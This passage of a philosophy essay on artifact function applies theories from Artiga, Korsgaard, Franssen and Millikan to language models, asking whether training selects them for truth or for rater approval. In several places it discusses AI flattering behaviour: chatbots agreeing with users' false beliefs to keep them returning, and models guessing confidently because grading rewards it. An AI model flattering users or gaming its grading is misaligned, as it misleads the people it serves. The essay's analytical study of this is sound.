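A theory of function can't ignore artifacts with phantom functions, which are functions that people believe an artifact has but that it can't perform. People have copied fertility talismans for centuries, but if no talisman has ever made anyone fertile, success at this can't explain the copying. Preston accepts in an encyclopedia article that denying functions to such artifacts is much less plausible than denying them to failed prototypes, because artifacts with phantom functions are so common, including amulets and useless medicines.

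A selected-effect theorist might look for something that talismans really do. Perhaps they comfort people, and people make more of them for that reason. If so, their function is to comfort people, and a talisman that comforts a woman has worked as it should even if she never conceives. This may well be what an anthropologist wants to know, but the woman would not agree that the talisman worked.

Preston later proposed a criterion on which phantom functions can be proper functions after all. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, argues that this criterion can't explain why a thing is supposed to do what it never does, and that it conflicts with Preston's account of how copies of new prototypes get their functions. Holm prefers an approach Preston had suggested earlier.

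Preston points out that intentionalists face the problem too, since people may go on making an amulet out of tradition or respect for authority, without intending it to protect anyone or believing that it can. Artiga answers that this is a problem only for intentionalists who say that the intention must explain why people keep making the object. Still, if nobody intended the amulet to ward off evil, an intentionalist would have no grounds for saying that this was its function. This seems acceptable, since an object that everyone makes and wears only out of habit may have become jewellery.

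### Artiga's two conditions

Intentionalists easily explain prototypes and amulets but have trouble with functions that nobody intended, such as the totem pole's. Theories based on copying have the opposite strengths. Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory uses both ideas. It describes what makes an effect F a paradigm case, or central example, of an artifact's function:

- the artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F;
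- an agent with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it to do F.

Driving nails meets both conditions for hammers. Warding off evil meets only the second for amulets, because no amulet has ever done it. Strengthening a tribe's identity meets only the first for totem poles. Blocking the wind meets neither for a rock that happens to do it, so it is not the rock's function. Artiga holds that meeting one condition is probably enough for an artifact to have a function, but he counts such artifacts as marginal cases. He takes this approach from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats honeybees as a central example of a population that can evolve by natural selection, and sponges as marginal because they have no special division of labor for reproduction.

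Artiga gives reasons to think that the marginal cases really are different. You can predict a good deal about an umbrella's shape from knowing that it is for keeping off rain, but hardly anything about an amulet from knowing that it is for warding off evil. People who make and use hammers know what hammers are for, while those who carve and gather round a totem pole may not know its unintended function. Each condition also comes in degrees. Spencer Silver, who invented the adhesive for Post-it notes, was trying to make an extremely strong one. The notes get their function from what users do with them and from the copying that followed.

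Critics might say that Artiga has combined two theories under one name. He replies that describing a typical bird as flying, laying eggs and having feathers doesn't give the word "bird" three senses, even though penguins fit the description less well than robins do. But penguins and robins also share ancestors, which gives us a reason to group them together that doesn't depend on the description. An amulet that has never worked and a totem pole with an unintended effect share neither of Artiga's conditions. We can ask what each is for, but that is the similarity the theory was supposed to explain.

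Another objection is that the second condition allows absurd functions. If someone intends a tea bag to carry her to the moon, then that is its function. Houkes and Vermaas would require some reason to think that an object can do what we say it is for. Artiga resists this, partly because of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart in water to one part in 10⁴⁰⁰. When scientists say that it can't treat illness, they assume that treating illness is what it is for. He adds that a phone with a ruined circuit board is still supposed to make calls, even if it never will again. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that such a phone keeps its function if someone could repair it, but Artiga replies that it could then gain or lose a function whenever repair techniques changed. He answers the tea bag objection by saying that people hardly ever have such intentions. This explains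 why such cases are rare, but his theory still implies that the tea bag fails whenever it doesn't carry her to the moon.

A related worry is that an intention could turn one kind of thing into another. If a coffee machine is whatever has the function of making coffee, someone could turn a pipe cleaner into one just by planning to make coffee with it. Artiga answers that function is only part of what makes something the kind of artifact it is. Some artifacts, such as sandcastles, may have no function, and others keep their identity when their main function changes. A central function also counts for more than a marginal one, as with the coin that someone uses as a screwdriver.

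Artiga's ranking helps less when an artifact has two marginal functions and no central one. Suppose a company's engineers and customers all want its health chatbot to give accurate answers, but the company has kept launching such chatbots because people enjoy being agreed with and come back. If the earlier chatbots were seldom accurate, giving accurate answers meets only the second condition, and agreeing with people meets only the first. A chatbot that confirms a user's mistaken belief about knuckles and arthritis would then perform one of its functions and fail at the other, and Artiga's theory gives neither function priority.

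## Does a standard that measures an artifact also bind it?

Even if everyone agreed that the health chatbot is for giving accurate answers, and so is defective when it blames arthritis on knuckle-cracking, it might have no reason to answer differently. A kettle that leaves the water cold is defective too, and nobody thinks it has neglected a duty. Some philosophers nevertheless believe that we can learn how standards bind people by looking at how they apply to houses and toasters. If they are right, it may be easier than it looks to get from "this thing fails a standard" to "this thing ought to do better."

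### Why a house should keep out the rain

Someone building a house might ask why it should have a roof. Without one, it won't shelter anybody. But why should it shelter anybody? Silverstein (2016) explains Christine Korsgaard's answer in *Teleology and Normativity*. In her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, she holds that a house just is a habitable shelter, so anyone who asks this has not understood what a house is. She calls providing shelter a constitutive standard for houses, meaning one that applies to a thing just because of the kind of thing it is. She reserves the word "defect" for failures to meet such a standard.

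Other standards come from outside the artifact's kind. If you paint your house fluorescent purple, your neighbours may call it a bad house because it is ugly. You can understand what a house is and still ask why yours should be pretty. To answer, they would need a further reason, such as the price you hope to sell it for.

Korsgaard's view has trouble accounting for very bad houses. She thinks an object belongs to a kind because of its internal organisation, and a house is something organised so that it can shelter people. A building that can't shelter anyone then seems not to be a house, rather than to be a bad one. Aristotle accepted a similar result for eyes, holding that a blind man's eye is an eye in name only. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism Without Normative Thresholds*, quotes Peter Railton's comparison with a chemist who finds that a metal has atomic number 82 and so learns that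 it isn't gold, rather than that it is defective gold.

Korsgaard replies that being a house is a matter of degree. Similarly, she says that an out-of-date encyclopedia is a poor encyclopedia, but an extremely out-of-date one may be just a collection of nineteenth-century opinion. Silverstein objects that the worse a building is as a house, the less of a house it is and the less the standard for houses applies to it, so the criticism weakens just when it should be strongest. Lindeman also doubts that being bad enough at something can stop a thing from being that thing. She recalls some very bad coffee that another philosopher told her was so bad it wasn't coffee. Lindeman maintains that it was coffee and that the remark was a figure of speech, which the other philosopher refused to accept even years later.

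On a simpler account, a house is *for* sheltering people, perhaps because its builder intended it to be. A building that shelters nobody can then be fully a house and still be thoroughly defective. Silverstein thinks this works for houses, although Korsgaard can't adopt it without giving up her view of what determines a thing's kind. But this account also brings back the dispute about functions, because someone who classifies GPT-3 as a health adviser and someone who classifies it as a predictor of text can each find a standard internal to the kind they have chosen.

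### Good toasters and terrible assassins

Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses such standards in terms of "goodness-fixing kinds". *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge* (Smith, 2018) explains that if you understand what one of these kinds is, you can rank its members from best to worst. Anyone who knows what toasters are for can rank those that don't heat up as the worst, whereas knowing what a pebble is doesn't tell you how to rank pebbles.

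Smith's own example is the heart. The best hearts pump enough blood, worse ones barely do, and the worst don't pump at all. Smith points out that we can describe this ranking in purely factual terms. When a doctor asks why a patient's heart isn't doing what it is supposed to do, we can explain the question in terms of that heart's place in the ranking. Smith concludes that there is no general gap between facts and claims about what ought to be.

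Thomson says that "A toaster ought to toast bread", and she takes such claims as a model for claims about what people ought to do. Silverstein thinks they are a poor model, because the standard for toasters or knives does not by itself give anyone a reason to do anything. A knife made of cotton would be a terrible knife, but even a professional knife-maker has no reason to choose steel unless somebody needs the knife to cut. Silverstein also judges that his wife would be a terrible assassin, without finding any fault with her. Similarly, we can call arsenic a very good poison without recommending it.

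Thomson could reply that her claim about toasters is true and that she didn't mean it as advice to the toaster. Silverstein doesn't mind if she calls the claim "normative", but he denies that such a standard can justify criticising anybody. The assassin is his best example because his wife, unlike a toaster, could understand the standard and try to meet it. That ability still gives her no reason to do so.

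Chess illustrates the same difference. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, compare moving a pawn three spaces with driving drunk. Both break a rule, but only drunk driving is seriously wrong. Some philosophers explain this by saying that only the reasons against drunk driving are "robust" or "genuine". Even the chess rule, though, is a rule for players, so when a child pushes a pawn three spaces, only the child has broken it.

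### What binds the builder

In a passage that Lindeman quotes, Korsgaard says that a principle has authority over a person only if it is constitutive of something the person is committed to, something she "either is doing or has to do". According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Korsgaard argues that a builder can't try to make a house without trying to make something that can provide shelter. If he leaves out the roof to save money, he fails at what he set out to do.

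He could free himself from the standard by giving up the project. A carpenter who puts up the front of a house for a film set doesn't need to make it keep out the rain, because he isn't trying to build a house.

This explanation can't apply to the house, which isn't trying to do anything. Korsgaard sometimes writes as if objects did try, as when she says that a student's verbless string of words "wants to be a sentence and fails". Silverstein answers that strings of words don't want anything, and that the author intended to write a sentence. When a roof leaks, the standard for houses may give the builder a reason to repair it, but there is nothing the house should have done differently.

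Korsgaard wants to explain morality in a similar way. According to Garnett's review of her book, she argues that anyone trying to act is necessarily trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, which she thinks include the basic principles of morality. Agents can't avoid acting, so they can't escape these principles the way the carpenter can escape the standard for houses. Philosophers dispute whether this argument succeeds, but even if it does, it applies only to things that act.

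### Reasons for the people who use artifacts

If an artifact's standard doesn't give the artifact any reasons, it may still give some to people. Franssen (2006), in *The normativity of artefacts*, builds a whole analysis on this idea. He starts from Jonathan Dancy's view that a normative fact is the fact that something makes a difference to what a person should do, believe or desire. Slightly simplified, Franssen's two main definitions are:

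- An artifact is a *good* drill if it has features that give anyone who wants to drill a hole a reason to use it for drilling.
- An artifact is a *malfunctioning* drill if it has features that give anyone who wants to drill a hole a reason not to use it for drilling.

Franssen also assumes that the circumstances are suitable and that the person has the necessary skill. A twelve-year-old, for example, has a reason not to drive to school even in an excellent car. The reason not to use a malfunctioning artifact applies only to using it for its proper function, so a burnt-out iron can still make a good paperweight.

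The reason also does not always settle what to do. A robber whose gun jams may still find it useful, because waving it could be enough to get him the money.

People also have a reason not to drill with a stone, but Franssen doesn't count a stone as a malfunctioning drill because nobody designed it for drilling. His analysis explains why it matters to people that a drill is defective, but it uses the designer's purpose to determine which things are drills.

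Franssen thinks the claim that a car ought to start is a category mistake if taken literally, because only people act for reasons. Like De Ridder, he explains the claim as one about what the speaker is entitled to expect, given the evidence or someone's promise. If the car then fails to start, any broken promise is the manufacturer's.

On this analysis, the worried woman has a reason not to ask GPT-3 about her joints, but that reason doesn't apply to the novelist who wants superstitious dialogue. Franssen might not say that the model malfunctions, though. He thinks a whole type of artifact can be poor but can hardly malfunction, because if no copy of a drill worked at all, it would be hard to see how people could still identify it as a drill. Since GPT-3 gives some accurate answers, he could call it a poor health adviser if we know of better ones or can say how to improve it.

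### A thumbscrew that works

Franssen's definition of a good artifact is more uncomfortable when applied to instruments of torture than to drills. The Science Museum Group's *Thumbscrew, steel, probably French, 1601-1850* describes how an interrogator placed a prisoner's thumb between a screw and a metal plate, then tightened the screw, which could crush the thumb to a pulp. If the screw turned smoothly and the plate held firm, the thumbscrew was a good one. On Franssen's definition, anyone who wanted to crush a thumb therefore had a reason to use it.

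Franssen is concerned with reasons on rational grounds, which depend only on whether the device suits the user's goal. He keeps these separate from moral reasons, and says the judgement that one ought not to kill one's neighbour has nothing to do with the quality of the knife. This gives him an answer to people who object that a torturer has no reason at all to crush thumbs. An interrogator can have a reason to prefer a smooth thumbscrew and also an overwhelming moral reason not to use it.

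This answer works, but it shows that calling something a good thumbscrew expresses little approval of it. A smooth screw suits the interrogator, but it also gives anyone who cares about the prisoner a reason to hide the device. If the screw rusts solid, the thumbscrew is malfunctioning, but nobody should repair it. A thumbscrew harms people by performing its function, whereas Vaesen's X-ray hair remover worked but gave people cancer as a side effect.

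Franssen allows that an artifact can be morally good, which is a separate judgement from whether it works. His example is a public litter basket, whose features give people a moral reason to promote its use, whatever they want. By the same reasoning, a thumbscrew would be morally bad, since people have a moral reason to oppose its use.

### A thumbscrew that nobody will use again

The museum's thumbscrew can also test whether defects depend on users. Suppose its screw has seized and nobody will ever want to crush a thumb with it again. A curator can still call it broken, even though this no longer affects anyone's plans.

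Franssen's definition can accommodate this because it is conditional. If someone wanted to crush a thumb, she would have a reason not to use this device. He included the condition partly so that we could call artifacts good or poor without having an interested user in view. But the conditional holds because the device was for crushing thumbs and its screw no longer turns. Those facts already seem enough to make it broken, so the imagined user's reason looks more like a consequence of the defect than what makes the device defective.

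Eaton describes a thinner kind of normativity that suits the curator's judgement better. She quotes Millikan's remark that normative terms can indicate "any kind of measure from which actual departures are possible", and she distinguishes this sense from the evaluative one used in morality and art. By such a measure, her Martian archaeologist could find a fork bent out of shape even though everyone who might have eaten with it was dead. The view also suggests an answer to the designer David Pye, who thought that if objects really had activities proper to them, Newton would have taken note. An obligation on forks may have no place in physics, but a measure that comes from the history of how people copied them is compatible with it.

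However, almost anything can serve as a standard for measuring an artifact. A hammer fails the standard of weighing less than a feather, but it isn't defective. A theory of function has to identify which standard counts, whether it appeals to the history of copying, as Eaton and Millikan do, or to somebody's purposes. Franssen's account is still useful because it explains why people pay attention to some departures from a standard and ignore others.

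### How it works and what it should do

On De Ridder's account, engineers can explain how an artifact works without first settling any of this. He separates what an artifact is for from how its structure enables it to do that. To explain the second, an engineer can work down from the whole to its parts, as Cummins does with the assembly line, or up from the parts. Someone explaining the thumbscrew would describe how turning the screw forces it down towards the plate, and would not need to say that the screw ought to move.

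If the screw has seized, the engineer instead describes how the parts should have moved, or would have moved if the thread were clean. De Ridder says that the engineer's explanation gets this "should" from the theory of function, to which it can "pass the buck". He thinks such explanations are still worth giving, because people can find out what went wrong only by comparing how the artifact behaves with how it was supposed to work.

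The same division applies to GPT-3. Even a complete explanation of how it produces its answer about arthritis would not settle whether the answer is a mistake, or show that anything obliges the model to give a better one.

### What it would take to be bound

According to *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, Joseph Raz thinks that a norm includes a subject, meaning the people it requires to do something. The claim that a toaster ought to toast bread doesn't mention any people. The paper treats the need for a subject as a weakness in Raz's account, since it leaves no room for norms that apply to artifacts. But perhaps the subjects of these norms are the people who use the artifacts. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, argues that proper functions give people "institutional reasons" for using artifacts. A hotel guest may have such a reason not to boil eggs in the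 kettle in her room.

So settling whose standard applies to a trained model does not show that the model has any reason to meet it, even if training gave the model a standard of its own. If the company's purposes set the standard and the model repeats the knuckle myth, the company has a reason to train it further. If the users' purposes set it, the worried woman has a reason to look elsewhere.

To have such a reason, the model would need at least the capacity to recognise that a standard applies to what it is doing and to act differently as a result. A child who takes back a chess move because she remembers the rule has this capacity. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, but few people would say that it recognises a standard. Smith requires less of an agent, which he defines as anything with the capacity to know the world it lives in and to satisfy its desires there.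 He allows for agents that can't think, which might have desires without understanding any standard.

Someone who can recognise a standard may still have no reason to meet it. A guard ordered to use a thumbscrew on a prisoner could understand how to do the job well and have good reason to do it badly. Similarly, a model that understood what its makers wanted would need something more to be bound by it, perhaps a commitment of its own or a moral reason.

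It is hard to tell from behavior which systems have this capacity. A chatbot that withdraws its answer about arthritis when a user objects may do so because the answer is false. But chatbots also sometimes accept a false claim because a user keeps repeating it, and in a single conversation the two can look the same.

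## What does training select a model for?

A chatbot's habits of correcting itself and of giving in to users could have different histories, even if they look alike in a conversation. Training may have strengthened whatever led to true answers, or whatever pleased the people who rated them. Some philosophers think this history both explains a model's behavior and gives the model and its parts functions, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. On this view, a model could fail at what training selected it for, regardless of what its makers or users wanted.

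### How training resembles natural selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend this view as part of their argument that language models represent the world. They draw on theories, including Millikan's, in which an inner state's function is what its representational content depends on. Training adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a measure of its prediction error. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss are more likely to persist, just as traits that help animals survive and reproduce are. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

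The most obvious difference between natural selection and training is that mutations are random, whereas in training the computer works out which small changes would reduce the loss and makes them. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because in both cases optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it. Breeders also push a population in a chosen direction, and a Basset Hound's ears still have a function.

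Optimisation alone can't give something a function, though. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also ends up at a minimum, but being low is not its function. Training differs because the model uses its current weights to predict a word, and how well it does affects what the weights will be next. The trained model therefore has its weights partly because of what similar weights did earlier, which is the kind of explanation that selected-effect theories require.

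Such an explanation doesn't imply that every part of the model has a function. A single adjustment can change billions of weights, and some of those changes may be side effects that don't help, like the sound the heart makes when it pumps blood.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, the loss for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.61 when *p* is 0.01.

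Suppose the training text often contains the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" The next word is "Yes" 70% of the time and "No", the true answer, 30% of the time. A model that gives the two words those same probabilities has an expected loss of

0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

A truthful model that gives "No" a probability of 99% and "Yes" 1% has an expected loss of

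0.7 × (−ln 0.01) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.99) ≈ 3.23.

By pretraining's measure the truthful model is much worse, and further pretraining would push it towards the myth.

No other way of dividing the probability between the two words gives an expected loss below 0.61. If *q* is the probability of "Yes", the expected loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). It is lowest where its slope, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), equals zero, which happens at *q* = 0.7. So a model that is almost sure of the myth, giving "Yes" 99%, also has a higher expected loss, about 1.39, than one that matches the shares. Pretraining favours giving each answer the share that writers give it, whether or not the answer is true. If most writers were right about knuckles, the same formula would favour "No".

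However, the loss measures the model's probabilities, and users see only the words chosen using them. Engineers decide how a chatbot chooses those words. If it always picks the likeliest one, it will answer "Yes" every time, even though nearly a third of the writers disagreed. A model that predicts the writers' answers very well can therefore still repeat a myth constantly.

A model can get a loss below 0.61 only if the surrounding text contains more information about the answer. Suppose that three quarters of these questions come from discussion forums, where 90% of the answers are "Yes", and one quarter from medical websites, where only 10% are. The overall share of "Yes" is still 70%. A model that can tell the two sources apart, and gives "Yes" a probability of 90% on the forums and 10% on the medical websites, has an expected loss of about 0.33.

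Goldstein and Levinstein appeal to this kind of gain when they answer the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce patterns in text. They point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. In the knuckle example, though, the model benefits from recognising who is writing, and knowing about joints helps it only where the writers know about them too.

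### Functions beyond the next word

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how anything inside a language model could be about the world when the model has received only text. The problem goes back to Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word would only lead to more words.

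Coelho Mollo and Millière think an inner state must meet two conditions to be about something. First, it must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. They think models meet this condition easily, because people who live in the world wrote the text the models are trained on. Most people, too, know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them. But carrying information doesn't explain how a state can be wrong, since smoke without fire is not a mistake. So the second condition is that selection or learning gave the state the function of carrying that information.

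They distinguish two kinds of function. A language model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on text. An *ultimate* function is a broader goal that the model serves by predicting tokens, such as describing real events accurately, and success at that depends on how things are in the world. If the arthritis answer is the most likely continuation, it fulfils the proximate function but can still fail an ultimate one.

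In the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the clearest source of ultimate functions is fine-tuning on human feedback. In the paper's simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose solely by which has more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Patterns of activity inside the model that carry information about, say, joints now persist because they help it give true answers. A false answer about joints is therefore a failure, even if many people would have written it.

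The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator, but the alarm's function is still to detect predators.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model's output has meaning, since pretraining gives models most of their impressive abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a model performs and what counts as success for it are separate questions. This seems right, because a short course of training can change which answers count as mistakes without making the model much more capable, just as a new rule can change what counts as a foul without making anyone a better footballer.

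Goldstein and Levinstein also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes produce ultimate functions. Their best case is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They report that the researchers could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers had left a quarter of possible games out of the training, and the model did equally well on those, so it had not simply memorised games. When the researchers changed the internal activity as if a disc had been flipped, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

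If training kept these internal patterns because they tracked the board, a pattern that corresponds to a white disc is wrong when the disc is black, even if the model happens to predict a legal move. This standard applies to a part of the model and goes beyond the loss on the next move.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to a pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern becomes active when the model receives a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentions it, in many languages. If the pattern's function is to represent the bridge, it is in error when it responds to something else. When researchers forced its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. That was an error, but it gave no reason to think the model was defective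 before they interfered, just as the practical joker's removal of the microphone gave no reason to think the phone had left the factory broken.

Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are a special case. Othello has fixed rules, and a record of legal moves can't be wrong about the board the way people are wrong about knuckles. In the earlier calculation, a pattern that tracked the medical facts would have reduced the loss on the medical websites and increased it on the forums, unless the model also tracked who was writing. Pretraining is therefore most likely to select for tracking the world where text follows the world closely. It is least likely to do so on subjects where misconceptions are widespread, and a separate standard of truth would matter most there.

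### Warsaw or Kraków?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, shows that whether a model's answer is correct can depend on how we describe its task. Asked for the capital of Poland, a model answers "Warsaw". Suppose Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write. Nothing in the model has changed, so we can't choose between the two descriptions just by watching it answer.

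Williams looks for the answer in training, using Nicholas Shea's idea that a system succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped to establish its present dispositions. Pretraining does not penalize a false continuation if it is the most likely one, so a purely pretrained model's task is to predict tokens. In fine-tuning on human feedback, raters may reject an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that fine-tuning can select against answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", which includes falsehood, and not merely because they are unlikely.

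His view affects how researchers should test the parts of a model. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. In one experiment that Williams describes, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models named Poland's capital by adding a list of numbers partway through. When the researchers added the same list in other cases, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu", although the addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

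This arithmetic might exploit either the real relation between countries and capitals or the way people use the words. Usually the two agree, but people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams suggests adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. A purely pretrained model performs better when it gives higher probabilities to the words people actually wrote, and a suitably fine-tuned model performs better when it gives more accurate answers.

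Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test. They shifted a model's internal numbers for a city away from values that matched its real location, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams thinks the experiment can't settle what the numbers are for. The researchers judged the models by whether their answers were true, although the models had only been pretrained, and they didn't test the rival explanation based on word statistics. So an experimenter needs some view of what a model is for before she can tell which of its parts are working well.

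### Does fine-tuning select for truth or for approval?

The argument from fine-tuning depends on describing what the raters rewarded. Williams borrows an example about frogs, which snap at small black things that fly past. Frogs kept doing this because these things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even if the thing was small, black and flying.

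A frog gets no food from snapping at an inedible speck, but a model earns the same reward for a false answer that a rater believes as for a true one. If raters think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, fine-tuning will strengthen that answer. Training rewards the answers that raters approve of, so it rewards true answers only when raters recognise them as true. When a second model's predicted ratings serve as the reward, even a rater's approval matters only as far as that model can predict it.

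Williams could reply that raters rejected many answers because the answers were false, so truth helps to explain the habits the model ended up with. This does differ from pretraining, where nobody checks whether answers are true. But it doesn't show that the model's function is to be truthful rather than to give answers that raters approve of. Both descriptions fit the cases where the raters were right, but only the second fits the cases where they were wrong, because training still strengthened the answers they approved of.

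In a summary of their paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to human concepts. Perhaps fine-tuning on health questions selects for something like "the sort of thing a cautious doctor would write", which overlaps with truth but isn't the same. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that a model's connection to the world is what matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

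The company could try to break the tie by pointing to its instructions. If it told the raters to reward truth, then a rater who approved a myth made a mistake, and the company trained the model on that mistake. This description is sensible, but it relies on what the company wanted, so the history of rewards no longer sets the standard alone.

### Is a made-up answer a malfunction?

A language model asked for an obscure person's birthday may give a date without good evidence for it. Perhaps nobody ever wrote that date, so the error differs from repeating a misconception. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that such inventions begin in pretraining, because birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. They expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear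 only once.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think this often fails because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance. Students graded this way also do best by answering every question.

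Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers and basing the penalty for errors on that threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. With a chance *p* of being right, the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75. A random guess at a birthday would score about −2.99 on average, so the model does better by saying it doesn't know, which scores zero.

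Pretraining does not clearly establish whether a model that invents a person's birthday is defective. It scores the probabilities the model assigns to words other people wrote, and the model writes nothing of its own. A model that spreads its probability sensibly over all the days of the year has predicted as well as its evidence allows. The false statement appears only when a chatbot picks one of those days and displays it.

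In grading, guesses earned points only when they were right, so an invented birthday fails to do what guesses were for. But habitually guessing earned more points than admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses is working as this kind of grading selected it to work. Similarly, in Millikan's example of mating displays, a display that attracts no mate has failed, but there may be nothing wrong with the bird. By this standard, the birthday is a failed guess and the model is not defective, though that doesn't help a user who needed the right date.

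The verdict also depends on how people use the tests. A test shapes a model's function only if engineers use similar grading as a reward in training, or if a company keeps the highest-scoring version and discards the others, because ranking finished models does not by itself select any of them.

### One model without offspring

Choosing between finished versions of a model looks more like natural selection than the rest of training does. Natural selection requires a population in which some members leave more descendants than others, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning alter a single model step by step. It is also imprecise to say that training "keeps" useful weights, because most weights may change slightly at every step. Millikan's direct proper functions also require copying, and the successive states of one model are not obviously copies in her sense.

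Williams avoids the difficulty by comparing training with learning. Following Shea, he lists three processes that can establish a disposition and give it a standard of success: natural selection, helping a single organism survive, and learning from feedback. An animal that finds food by doing something becomes more likely to do it again, even if it never reproduces. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that on some leading theories learning is enough. They add that engineers select among model designs, as they do with other artifacts.

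Learning seems the better comparison because it preserves the important point that earlier results explain present dispositions. But it makes functions easy to acquire. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers, which hold a temperature or speed steady, until they behave well. He asks what the difference is, since a person judges success in both cases.

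A selection theorist can accept that tuning gives a controller's settings a function. Controllers can be out of tune, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models represent things, not that they understand them. Kryszak's other suggestion, that the human judge sets the standard, is a bigger problem for the theorist. In ordinary training we can't easily tell whether the standard comes from the rewards or from the people who chose them, because the rewards roughly match what those people wanted.

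With a mistake in the training program, what training rewards would differ from what the engineer intended. Suppose she types a minus sign in the wrong place, so that fine-tuning strengthens the answers the raters rejected. The finished chatbot falsely tells users that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis. If the history of rewards sets the standard, the chatbot is doing what it is for, and an occasional true answer is a malfunction. The engineer would say that the training went wrong and that the chatbot is useless. The selection theorist can agree that it is useless, just as a breeder can regret a trait she bred by mistake. But the history of rewards gives us no grounds for calling the chatbot itself defective.

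### Which stage of training counts?

Even without mistakes, the stages of training reward different things. Repeating the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis can reduce the loss in pretraining, fine-tuning can then favor the truth, and a later stage that grades answers as right or wrong may encourage confident guesses. Eaton's example of Basset Hounds, whose ears changed function when breeders' reasons for selecting them changed, suggests that the most recent selection should determine function. By that rule, GPT-3's arthritis answer was a success after pretraining, but the same answer would be a failure if it came from a version fine-tuned for truth.

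The rule is hard to apply because later training doesn't fully replace earlier training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that the usual fine-tuning methods also limit how far the model can move from its earlier behavior, partly to keep its writing fluent. The last stage therefore still rewards some of what pretraining rewarded. Fine-tuning may also not cover some subjects, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it gives a model truth-related functions at least where it emphasised accuracy. If raters checked answers about history but saw none about health, it is unclear whether training selected for truthful answers in general or only about history.

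The distinction between proximate and ultimate functions works for Othello-GPT, where tracking the board helped it predict moves. It fits a fine-tuned chatbot less well, so treating prediction as the means and truth as the end may not settle the conflict. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "No" to 99%, the model is no longer predicting what writers will say, since 70% of them say "Yes". The 99% now reflects how strongly the model favours that answer. Engineers still describe such a model as predicting the next token, but after fine-tuning the phrase describes the form of its output more than a task it could succeed at.

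Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a user's prompt can set a temporary standard. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 the names of several colours with the numbers computers use to display them, and it could then supply the numbers for other colours. Success depended on the real structure of colours, and the model seemed to learn the task during the conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning, although the weights stay the same, because other research suggests that the model's processing works like a small round of training.

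If they are right, a novelist who supplies three superstitions about health and asks for a fourth has briefly made the knuckle myth the right answer. Most people would want that verdict, but the explanation stretches the idea of selection, because the examples make no lasting change to the model and no earlier answer has been rewarded. A simpler explanation is that the myth is the right answer because the novelist asked for a superstition.

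### An identical model with no history

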